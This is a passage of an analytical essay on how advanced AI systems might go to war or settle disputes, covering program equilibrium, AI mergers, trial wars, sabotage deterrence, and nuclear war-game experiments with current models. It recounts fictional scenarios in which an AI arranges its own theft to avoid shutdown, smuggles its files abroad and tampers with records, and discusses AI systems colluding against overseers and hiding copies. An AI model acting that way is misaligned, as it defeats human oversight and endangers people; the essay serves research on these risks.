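If one side doesn't regard war as a loss, there may be no deal that both sides would accept. Clifton describes two extreme cases. A purely spiteful system wants its rival to do as badly as possible. An unforgiving system would rather punish its rival for ever than accept anything less than the settlement it prefers. Two unforgiving systems that preferred different settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to make any.

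Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder forms would also make war more likely. Training might produce them by accident. If developers keep whichever system scores best relative to its opponents, a system can succeed by harming the others, even if doing so also harms itself. A system that learns from human behaviour might also copy aggression that people would regret. This cause of war could be stronger between AI systems than between states, because a state has citizens who suffer in a war and may want it to stop.

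Even moderate spite leaves much less room for a deal. If each side in the example counted every unit the other received as a loss of half a unit to itself, A would demand at least 57 instead of 50, and B at least 37 instead of 30. The bargaining range would shrink from 20 units to about 7. A disagreement of 7 percentage points about their chances of winning could then lead to war, whereas without spite the disagreement would have to exceed 20 points.

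## How AI systems could settle a dispute without war

Many of the wars in Fearon's theory happen because one side can't believe what the other says or promises. AI systems might have remedies for this that governments lack. They could read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. They could also build a joint successor to replace them, or agree to accept the result of a simulated or very small war.

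### Reading each other's code

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies interactions between AI systems, describes a version with money in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). Two strangers each choose between taking $1 and giving the other $3. Taking the dollar always leaves a player $1 better off, so both take it and get $1 each instead of $3. For rival AI systems, taking the dollar could represent a surprise attack, and giving the $3 could represent leaving the rival alone.

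Now suppose each player submits a program to play the game, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects by taking the dollar. If both players submit this program, each gets $3. If only one does, the other player gets at most $1, because the program takes the dollar. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, so Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. The program that reads the code also makes the move, so cooperation doesn't depend on a promise that a player could break later.

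Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can make any achievable outcome stable if each player gets at least as much as it could still get if the others did their worst to it. In the last section's example, war over a prize of 100 was worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If war is the worst that either can do to the other, a pair of programs could hold A and B to an even split or to a split of 69 to 31. Reading code can therefore make a deal binding, but the two sides still need some other way to choose one.

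The rule about identical programs is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a change as irrelevant as a comment in the code can make one such program defect against the other. Systems from rival developers would differ far more than that. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) warns that a population of these programs would be "akin to an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

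Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its rules of proof never prove anything false.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each one's choice depends on the other's. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Suppose a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system had a proof of it. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both cooperate. This works even if they are written in different programming languages, and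 the 2016 paper extends the result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. They design another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of the program that always cooperates. An AI system that stayed peaceful whatever its rivals did would therefore be safe from a rival that acted like FairBot, but not from one that acted like PrudentBot.

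A program can also predict what another will do by running it instead of using proofs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes such a program, which cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other forever. If the probability is 1%, the chain ends after 100 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that simulate each other can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, unless they share a source of random numbers.

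Rival systems might see only part of each other's code, or none of it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call full access a strong assumption. They study programs that have only a rough idea of which program they are facing. For example, two agents might know only that they run on the same family of models. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible, and cooperation also became more common when successful programs spread through a population. So even incomplete inspection might help keep the peace. Duclaux and colleagues present such cooperation as a danger, because AI agents that cooperate may be colluding against the people who oversee them.

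### Merging into a joint successor

In a *merger*, two AI systems hand control to a joint successor that serves both sets of goals. An early statement of the idea, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), compares the two systems to companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce their contracts and act without knowing everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get staff to act in the owners' interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems than to companies, because two AI systems could build a third to serve both their goals.

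In the simplest design, the successor maximises

*wU*ₐ + (1 − *w*)*U*ᵦ,

where *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ measure how well things go by A's goals and by B's, and *w* is the weight given to A's.

Suppose A and B are competing for 100 units of computing power. As before, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. But now each extra unit is worth less to a side than the one before, so that *x* units are worth 10√*x*. All 100 units are worth 100, and half of them are worth about 71.

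| Outcome | Units for A's goals | Units for B's goals | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Merger with equal weights | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 |
| Merger with a weight of 0.6 for A | 69 | 31 | 83 | 55 |

Both mergers are better than war for both sides. A treaty that divided the computers the same way would in theory be worth as much, but it would leave two armed systems facing each other. In the last section, A attacked because B was about to become stronger and couldn't be trusted to keep its promises. After a merger, there is no separate B to become stronger, and the successor keeps the weights it started with.

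The result depends on how the two sides value resources. If each extra unit were worth as much to them as the last, a successor with a weight of 0.6 for A would devote all 100 units to A's goals, and B would do better to fight. The two could instead draw lots to decide whose goals the successor adopts, with a 60% chance that A wins. Both would prefer this to war. Unlike in the last section's lottery, the loser couldn't back out, because it would already have handed everything to the successor.

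In one proposal from an online discussion, the two systems agree on a design for a successor, build it where both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. If each transferred a hundredth of its resources at a time, a system that cheated by stopping early would gain only about a hundredth. Shutting down is more difficult because each system would want the other to go first, but by then the successor should be far stronger than either.

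*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a sceptical forum post, objects that AI systems may have no explicit formula for their goals. If so, they couldn't add their goals together any more than two people could. This is a fair description of today's language models, whose goals nobody knows how to combine. Two more advanced systems might still train a successor together and check its decisions against what each of them would have wanted. But neither could be sure that a successor that passed these tests would keep behaving the same way once in power.

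### When the two sides expect different things

Fixed weights on each system's goals work well if both systems have the same beliefs about the world. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that systems with different beliefs can do better with weights that shift over time.

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before they see the cake, both therefore prefer the second policy, which in effect settles a bet between them. Critch and Russell prove that no robot that gives fixed weights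 to Alice's and Bob's preferences can offer both of them 27.

Their general result applies to efficient joint systems, meaning those where no other system would be better for one party without being worse for another. Such a system multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party's beliefs assigned to what the system has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes the ratio from 1:1 to 9:1 in Alice's favour. If they disagreed just as strongly about three unrelated matters and Alice was right each time, the ratio would reach 729:1.

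Two AI systems might disagree about how quickly they could build factories in space, or about an untested theory in physics. Each thinks its own prediction is probably right, so each expects the joint system to shift towards its own goals. This makes the merger more attractive to both than any fixed division. But they can't both be right. If the cake turns out to be green, Alice gets nothing, although she could have had a guaranteed 20. An AI system that agreed to a merger and was wrong about something important could find that the joint system controlled everything and gave almost no weight to its goals.

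Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties still uphold them once they know who won the bets. A system that has lost its bets but kept its weapons has a reason to back out, and even if the system has shut down and can't, its sponsor might try to. Critch and Russell had sponsors in mind, and hoped that a more attractive shared system would make two nations less likely to race each other to build powerful AI. They leave it to later work to consider parties that keep some control over the system after its creation, as nations almost certainly would.

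The weights also shift only if the parties still disagree after discussing their beliefs. Critch and Russell assume that each party knows what the other believes and doesn't change its mind. Two rational systems that shared all their evidence might have few disagreements left, in which case the weights would hardly change. Systems that kept secrets would disagree more often, but they might not know each other's beliefs well enough to write the contract.

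### Fighting a simulated or very small war

Rivals could also bet on who would win a war. One participant in an internet forum discussion suggested that two AI systems on the verge of war could agree on a way to predict the winner, such as simulating the war or fighting a real one in 1% of the universe, and bind themselves in advance to accept the result.

A trial war could work even when both sides are overconfident. In an example from the last section, A put its chance of victory at 0.6 and B put its own at 0.7, so no division of a prize worth 100 could satisfy both. Suppose they hold a trial war with the same odds as a full one, in which each side loses 0.1 instead of 10 and the winner takes the whole prize. A expects 59.9 from the trial and 50 from a full war, while B expects 69.9 and 60. Both prefer the trial, although at least one of them is wrong about its chances.

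Another participant had a hunch that a lack of information severe enough to cause a war might also prevent the trial. A would have to either put its secret weapons into the simulation, where B might discover them, or leave them out and accept a result that understated A's strength.

The first participant replied that B could bind itself to give A a larger share if an agreed check confirmed A's advantage. Others objected that if A admits it has a secret weapon, B knows to start looking for it. B may also have to reveal its own code to prove that its promise is binding, which would expose B's secrets as well. On this view, the two would need a neutral arbiter with control over all the relevant resources, so they would have to create something like a merged system before they could start to bargain. A's secret advantage might also be a method of cheating on such promises.

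The objection seems right for any simulation that either side can watch. A partial solution might be a sealed arbiter that both sides build together. It would take in their secrets, announce only how to divide the prize, and then erase itself. B might guess from a large award to A that A had a hidden advantage, but it wouldn't learn what the advantage was. Both sides would still have to trust the arbiter's code and the computer that ran it.

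A small real war wouldn't require either side to reveal its secrets beforehand, but it might give a misleading result. Each side would be tempted to save its best weapons in case the other broke the agreement. Some attacks also don't scale predictably. A method that disables one data centre might disable a thousand others that run the same software, or none if the victim repairs the flaw afterwards.

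The loser also has to accept the result. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a war and the two sides hold a trial with the same odds. If A can still go to war after losing the trial, B has to win both the trial and the war, and its chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Leaving aside the damage from fighting, B would be better off going straight to war, with a 10% chance of winning. A trial therefore can't replace a war unless something prevents the loser from starting one. A merger could do this if both sides handed over their weapons before the trial began.

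### What the two sides would have to prove

In Tennenholtz's model, the players give their programs to a shared computer, which runs both. Two hostile AI systems have no such computer unless they build one together. Otherwise, each has to make sure that its rival is running the code it shows.

A system could easily send its rival a harmless program and go on running a different one. One participant in the forum exchange concluded from this that any two sufficiently advanced systems would go to war, because cleverer systems would be better at faking the evidence. That conclusion is too strong, because it would be much harder to fake a successor while a rival watched every step of its construction. But an inspector would need close access to the other side's machines, and could use that access for sabotage.

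An inspector may not learn much even from genuine code. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares reading an AI's code, given today's limited understanding of such systems, to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, another forum post, argues that an agent can't fully understand another that is as powerful and complex as itself. Full understanding might not be necessary, since FairBot needs to prove only one fact about its opponent, but nobody knows how to prove such a fact about a large neural network. A system could redesign itself to be easier to check, but that might make it less capable.

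A superficial check of another system's code could be worse than no check. Oesterheld recalls in Filan's interview that many programs in an early Prisoner's Dilemma tournament searched their opponents' code for particular words as a sign of cooperation. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

Hidden copies are a separate problem, because even a perfect inspection of one system can't show whether a copy of it exists somewhere else. A could enter a merger honestly and still leave behind a copy with instructions to fight if the weights shifted against A's goals. Finding every disk that might hold such a copy would be hopeless. But a copy can't do much without chips and electricity, which are easier to track, so the two sides might be able to limit how powerful a hidden copy could become. Whether that would be enough depends on how much damage a weak system could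 do with a single cyberattack.

Each side would also want to know that the other hadn't committed itself to an extreme demand before the inspection. Suppose B examines A's code and finds proof that A will go to war unless it gets 69 of the 100 units. In the original example, war is worth 30 to B, so B does better by accepting the remaining 31. A has used an accurate inspection to take almost everything the two had to bargain over.

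B could adopt a policy of rejecting any demand that a rival had built into itself to gain an advantage. But A's code shows what A will do, not when or why it came to be that way. B would need trustworthy records of A's development, which A's sponsor might have kept secret or A might have altered. This could be the hardest of these problems because better inspection makes it easier for a system to prove that it can't back down, which gives it more reason to make itself unable to back down.

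### The merger in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario, includes a merger of this kind in one of its two endings. By 2029, the United States and China both have large numbers of advanced weapons and rely on superintelligent AI systems for advice. The two governments reach an apparent peace agreement that is really a compromise between the AI systems. The resulting joint system, Consensus-1, inherits the distorted values of both. It later kills almost all humans with a biological weapon.

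*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes an earlier merger in more detail. An American system called Agent-4 has goals that conflict with its developer's and expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its files. The leading Chinese system, Deep-1, starts a few copies of Agent-4, talks to them and decides to cooperate. To make sure neither cheats, they form an arrangement the scenario compares to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout the Chinese company.

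These stories are evidence only of what their writers find plausible, but they illustrate some of the difficulties. Deep-1 has Agent-4's complete files, which is more than most rivals could expect. Yet when the Chinese company decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4, the system first smuggles its files out to computers around the world. Elsewhere in the story, the American government has Agent-4 and another American system test each other for hidden goals, with full access to each other's memories and records. After a week, human scientists still can't tell from the results which system to trust, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its records.

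Consensus-1 also appears in the follow-up, where it enforces a treaty. According to a comment on LessWrong's copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, it would limit Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and Deep-2, the renamed Chinese system, to 50%, and leave the rest for humans to distribute. Such an enforcer would only have to measure the resources each of its makers used, without understanding or combining their goals. That could make it easier to build than a full merger, but it would have to remain stronger than the systems it policed.

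## What human sponsors can prevent, and which outcome is safer for people

In these scenarios, the AI systems bypass the governments they are supposed to serve and make peace with each other. If each system did only what its sponsor wanted, people would at least choose between war and a settlement. That would prevent some wars, but obedient systems could still end up fighting.

### Whether obedient systems would keep the peace

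An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its overseers want. Suppose two systems care only about computers and are competing for a prize worth 100. Each might count a short war as a loss of 1. The bargaining range equals their combined losses, so it would be only 2 units wide. Their governments would also count dead citizens and might each put the loss at 15. If the systems were intent-aligned and adopted their governments' view, the range would grow to 30 units, and a small misjudgement would be much less likely to cause a war.

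In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton and two colleagues argue that obedience may still not be enough. They mainly worry about *unendorsed conflict*, which AI systems cause through a series of decisions that none of their sponsors would endorse after proper reflection.

By this definition, a war can be unendorsed even if a government ordered it. Suppose a system wrongly reports that a rival is about to attack, and its government approves a first strike within minutes. The resulting war is unendorsed if, given a week to check the facts, neither government would have endorsed the decisions that led to it. A war of conquest that one government would still want after reflection is endorsed, even if it is terrible for everyone else. The Center on Long-Term Risk admits that the definition is vague, since it is unclear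 what counts as proper reflection. It also sets aside wars that sponsors clearly want, because it is examining changes to AI systems, which can't remove a purely human motive.

The forum post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* imagines two states that each want power over the other and have AI systems that obey them. Their leaders might think they had little to lose from war, because software costs almost nothing to copy and the fighting might stay in cyberspace. A peace treaty would be hard to enforce if neither state could detect the other's intrusions. The post suggests that evenly matched states might wage a long campaign of sabotage, with each act too small for the victim to notice.

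The post still concludes that obedient AI wouldn't greatly increase the probability of war. One reason is that a state with far better AI would meet no serious resistance, though few people would welcome that kind of peace. The other is the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that races to build better weapons lead to war less often than races to build more of them, because a new discovery can change which side is ahead at any time.

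### How obedient systems could start an unwanted war

AI systems that serve people with opposed aims would act far too quickly for those people to settle their disputes first, according to *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*. A government could require its system to ask before taking any irreversible step, but waiting can reduce its chance of winning. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, A's 60% chance of victory made war worth 50 to it. If asking permission cut that chance to 50%, war would be worth only 40, and A would have to accept a worse settlement. Each government therefore has a reason to let its system act without asking, although both would be safer if both systems had to ask. The governments could agree on such a rule, but compliance would be hard to check because military software is secret.

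A system may also bargain badly on its sponsor's behalf. Suppose two governments each tell their system to secure a fair share of the orbits around the Earth. One system decides that "fair" means in proportion to population and commits itself to getting 60%, while the other decides that it means in proportion to past investment and commits itself to getting 55%. They go to war over the 15% that both claim, even though both followed their instructions and either government would gladly have given it up.

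The Center on Long-Term Risk describes other ways this could happen. Sponsors might lock in a design that can't prove its strength or make binding promises. An AI system might unintentionally distort what its overseers want. A catastrophe could leave overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them. The system might then go on fighting for a government that no longer exists.

One possible remedy is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the two sides bargain that leaves both better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, A and B could keep their original demands but agree that if the demands clash, they will draw lots, giving each side the same chance of winning as it would have in a war. They would avoid the damage of fighting without having to agree on what is fair. But this works only if the loser accepts the draw and neither side raises its demands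 because a clash has become less destructive. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems or the people supervising them might lock in commitments that rule out such improvements.

All of this assumes that the systems are obedient. A commenter under *AI and the Probability of Conflict* objects that a system may obey only while its power stays within certain limits, and that an arms race pushes governments to exceed them. Governments that feared only each other would overlook this danger. In the commenter's example, officials accept another 5% risk of disaster to keep up with a rival. If they did this ten times, and each step carried a separate 5% risk, the total risk would be about 40%.

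Sponsors may have some influence even over a system that doesn't obey. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that fairly crude changes to training could make a system less spiteful or less inclined to take risks. The changes would have to come early, before the system learned to behave well just to get through training.

### Sabotage between sponsors

A government that doesn't trust a rival's AI system could try to stop its development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other in this way. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt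 and Wang think the superpowers are already in this position.

A rival would probably start by spying on the project. Its agents or hackers might then quietly corrupt a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and then, if necessary, fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, which can take three to five times as long and still leaves the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

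Even unreliable sabotage can deter a state from racing ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who favour racing. If neither state races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, and if both race, each gets 2. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument depends only on the order of these numbers, but we can also use them to illustrate what sabotage might change. Suppose sabotage stops a lone racer with probability *q* and leaves that state with 1. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 3 if *q* is above one third. A state that expects its rival to hold back would then do better to hold back too.

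Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing. They favour cooperation, but accept that carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative. They also list preventive war among the dangers of a race, especially if the states face a commitment problem.

Deterrence by sabotage also requires a target that can be found. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that states couldn't enforce a ban on dangerous AI because they can't detect its development the way they can detect a missile test. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that building superintelligence would require a huge facility that satellites could easily see. They seem right as long as training takes enormous numbers of chips. But destroying the facility would achieve little once a finished system had hidden copies of itself elsewhere.

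Better defences could make MAIM more dangerous. If data centres became very hard to hack, missiles might be the only way left to threaten them, and a state whose data centres were hit might answer with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a facility follows the rules. But if a foreign government can easily disable a data centre, a rival AI system may be able to do so just as easily. In the lag-attack-defence model, a follower survives by defending itself quickly, so a policy of staying vulnerable would help prevent a takeover by the leader's sponsor but make a takeover by the leading system easier.

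The historical precedent is mixed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If states carried out such threats against AI projects, they would probably use AI systems, so a policy meant to prevent a war between AI systems could start one.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

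The United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. Donald Trump said that AI, which he prefers to call "Super Intelligence", would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it exactly where it was.

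The agreement left most practical questions open. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into a website in either country might warrant a warning. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

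Trump and Xi planned to take up the idea again at a meeting of Pacific Rim leaders on 18 and 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

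A channel between the two governments could keep an accident from starting a war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that a break-in by its AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. A quick warning from the agents' home country would help if the other government believed it. The warning would be harder to believe if both governments also practised covert sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives cover to an attacker. Because saboteurs want their damage to look accidental, a government that truthfully reports an accident is less likely to be believed.

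### One winner or many

If sponsors can't prevent a struggle between AI systems, it matters to everyone else whether one system or several end up in control. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number of systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive with some powerful systems on their side than with a 10% chance that the only powerful system is on their side.

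The argument works only if there are many systems. If each has an independent 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that none does is 59% with five systems (0.9⁵), 35% with ten, and 12% with twenty. Few developers can currently build the most advanced AI, so there could easily be several powerful systems and none that shares human values.

The systems' values would also have to vary independently. If all developers trained their systems on similar data with similar methods, nearly all the systems might share human values, or nearly none might. In the extreme case, people would have the same 10% chance with a thousand systems as with one, and the thousand might also fight each other.

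The winner of a struggle may be less friendly than the average system, which is a reason to prefer many powers to a single winner. A system that cares about people might refuse to launch a surprise attack that would kill thousands of them, while a ruthless system would launch it. If ruthless systems are twice as likely to win, the chance that a single winner shares human values falls from 10% to about 5%. But if many powers survived and kept fighting, the same process could gradually eliminate the friendly ones.

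Wu also concludes that several competing AI systems would probably be safer for people than one. In the worst case Wu considers, AI systems treat people as slaves for as long as they are useful, then let them die out. But Wu assumes that no system can destroy or control the others, which leaves out the wars that would make such a world most dangerous.

### People as casualties and hostages

AI systems at war could kill many people without being hostile to them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war that neither side can win. Power stations would be obvious targets because computers need electricity, and destroying them would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. A system might also use biological weapons against the engineers who maintain its rival, since a pathogen can't infect either system.

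People could become a target because an AI system cares about them. Suppose system B cares about people and system A doesn't. If B would give up to 30 units of a disputed prize to prevent a massacre, A can gain up to 30 by threatening one. The same threat would be useless against a system that didn't care. B could adopt a policy of never giving in, but if A didn't believe it, or had already committed itself to the threat, A might carry it out.

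Comparing only survival and extinction leaves out outcomes that are worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing conflict between AI systems may be worthwhile even if people have lost control of them, because it could make such outcomes less likely. A single AI ruler that was indifferent to people might kill everyone, but it would have no rival to blackmail by making people suffer.

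### Whether AI systems would side against people

Peace between AI systems could also be bad for people. European empires fought one another for centuries, yet at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present. In 1900, eight powers sent a joint force to put down the Boxer uprising in China. Two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other four years later. AI systems might likewise cooperate against people while still fighting each other over other things.

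Weaker countries sometimes kept their independence between rival empires. Siam, now Thailand, did so between British Burma and French Indochina, partly because both empires found a buffer useful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein observe that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and suggest that people could do the same even if most AI systems didn't share their values.

Suppose system A has a strength of 45, system B has 40 and people have 15, and allies can combine their strengths. Neither system can defeat the other two parties combined, so both have a reason to want people on their side. People might also ask for less than a rival system would. If they wanted only to keep the Earth, a system with ambitions for the whole solar system could agree to that while giving up little of what it wanted.

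This influence may not last. If both systems double their strength every year while people's stays the same, A will have 90 after one year, compared with 95 for B and people together. After two years, A will have 180 and they will have 175, so A can defeat them without allies. People would then face a commitment problem, since A could break any promise it had made while it needed them.

AI systems might also find it easier to trust each other than to trust people, if they can inspect each other's code or merge. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that work to help AI systems cooperate could also help them collude against people. Sponsors could try to reduce this danger by insisting that people take part in any agreement between their systems and that the agreement protects people. Sponsors would have to secure these protections while the systems still needed people's consent.

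### What the comparison depends on

A simple formula shows how much depends on the assumptions. Give a world under one friendly ruler a value of 1 and any disaster a value of 0. If a single winner has a 10% chance of being friendly, that outcome is worth 0.10 on average. A world with many systems, a tenth of them friendly, is worth

(1 − *w*)(1 − *e*)*u*,

where *w* is the chance of a ruinous war, *e* is the chance that the systems shut people out if there is no such war, and *u* is how good the world is for people if neither happens.

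| How good a tenth of the power is for people (*u*) | Chance of ruinous war (*w*) | Chance that people are shut out (*e*) | Value of many systems | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 30% | 0.50 | Many |
| 0.9 | 50% | 80% | 0.09 | One, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.13 | Many, narrowly |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | Equal |
| 0.1 | 20% | 30% | 0.06 | One |

Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live well would probably choose a high *u*, because a tenth of the world's future resources could support everyone alive today in great comfort. For someone who values every additional galaxy equally, a tenth of the resources is only a tenth as good as all of them, and any risk of war makes a single winner the better choice.

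The risk of war also adds up over time. Even if *u* is 0.9 and the systems never shut people out, having many systems is better than having one only while the total chance of ruinous war stays below 89%. A risk of 1% a year would reach that level after about 220 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if lasting conflict is likely enough, people might be safer accepting the one-time risk of a single ruler, although on balance they favour many.

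The case for many systems is also weaker if developers get better at giving AI human values. If each system had a 90% chance of sharing them, a single winner would be worth 0.90, and a world with many systems would be worse if the chance of ruinous war exceeded 10%. But someone that confident in the systems' values would have little reason to expect them to start such a war.

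## What present AI systems do when set against each other

Nobody can yet test how superintelligent rivals would behave, but researchers have set today's language models against each other in war games, simulated markets and shared computer systems. In most of these experiments, researchers give each model a role or a task and record what it does. The results are therefore better evidence of how models pursue goals they are given than of which goals they would choose on their own.

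### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended move and secretly chose its actual one. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. An accident sometimes made a nuclear-level choice more extreme, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

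| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14%, both times by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all of the 21 games except GPT-5.2's game against itself. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

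The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a side that made a concession lost ground unless its opponent conceded as much. A model that was only trying to win had a reason to escalate, whatever it might do outside the game. No model lost anything of its own when its country was destroyed. Payne also had the models play two leaders, one of whom was ambitious, unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

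Some of the models' reasoning also came from the scenarios. In every game about a rising and a declining power, models argued that they had to act before the balance shifted, which is the logic of Fearon's commitment problem. But the scenario already included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, so the games don't show that models would come up with this argument unprompted.

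In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back while its opponents escalated, and it lost every time. When there was a deadline, it won most of its games, sometimes by a sudden nuclear escalation near the end. Payne suspects that training GPT-5.2 to give answers that people rate as harmless made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a system that seems peaceful in ordinary tests might still attack when it expects to lose permanently.

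The sample is small, however. If GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses had fallen at random among its twelve games, all four games without a deadline would have had a 3% chance of being losses. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so something else in the stories may have caused the change.

Models could misjudge each other badly when the situation changed. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, so Claude predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a full nuclear strike and won. Claude had based its prediction on how GPT-5.2 behaved when it could still recover.

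Playing against a copy didn't guarantee peace. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. The copies saw only each other's past announcements and moves, so they couldn't use the mutual inspection that might let real AI systems trust each other.

Payne also describes earlier experiments. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which models made nearly 32,000 choices. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this lost them many points, and Claude adapted to its opponents. The tournaments provide far more data than the 21 war games, but a dilemma played for points is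 less like a war. The models in all these studies have since had successors, which may play differently.

### Competing businesses

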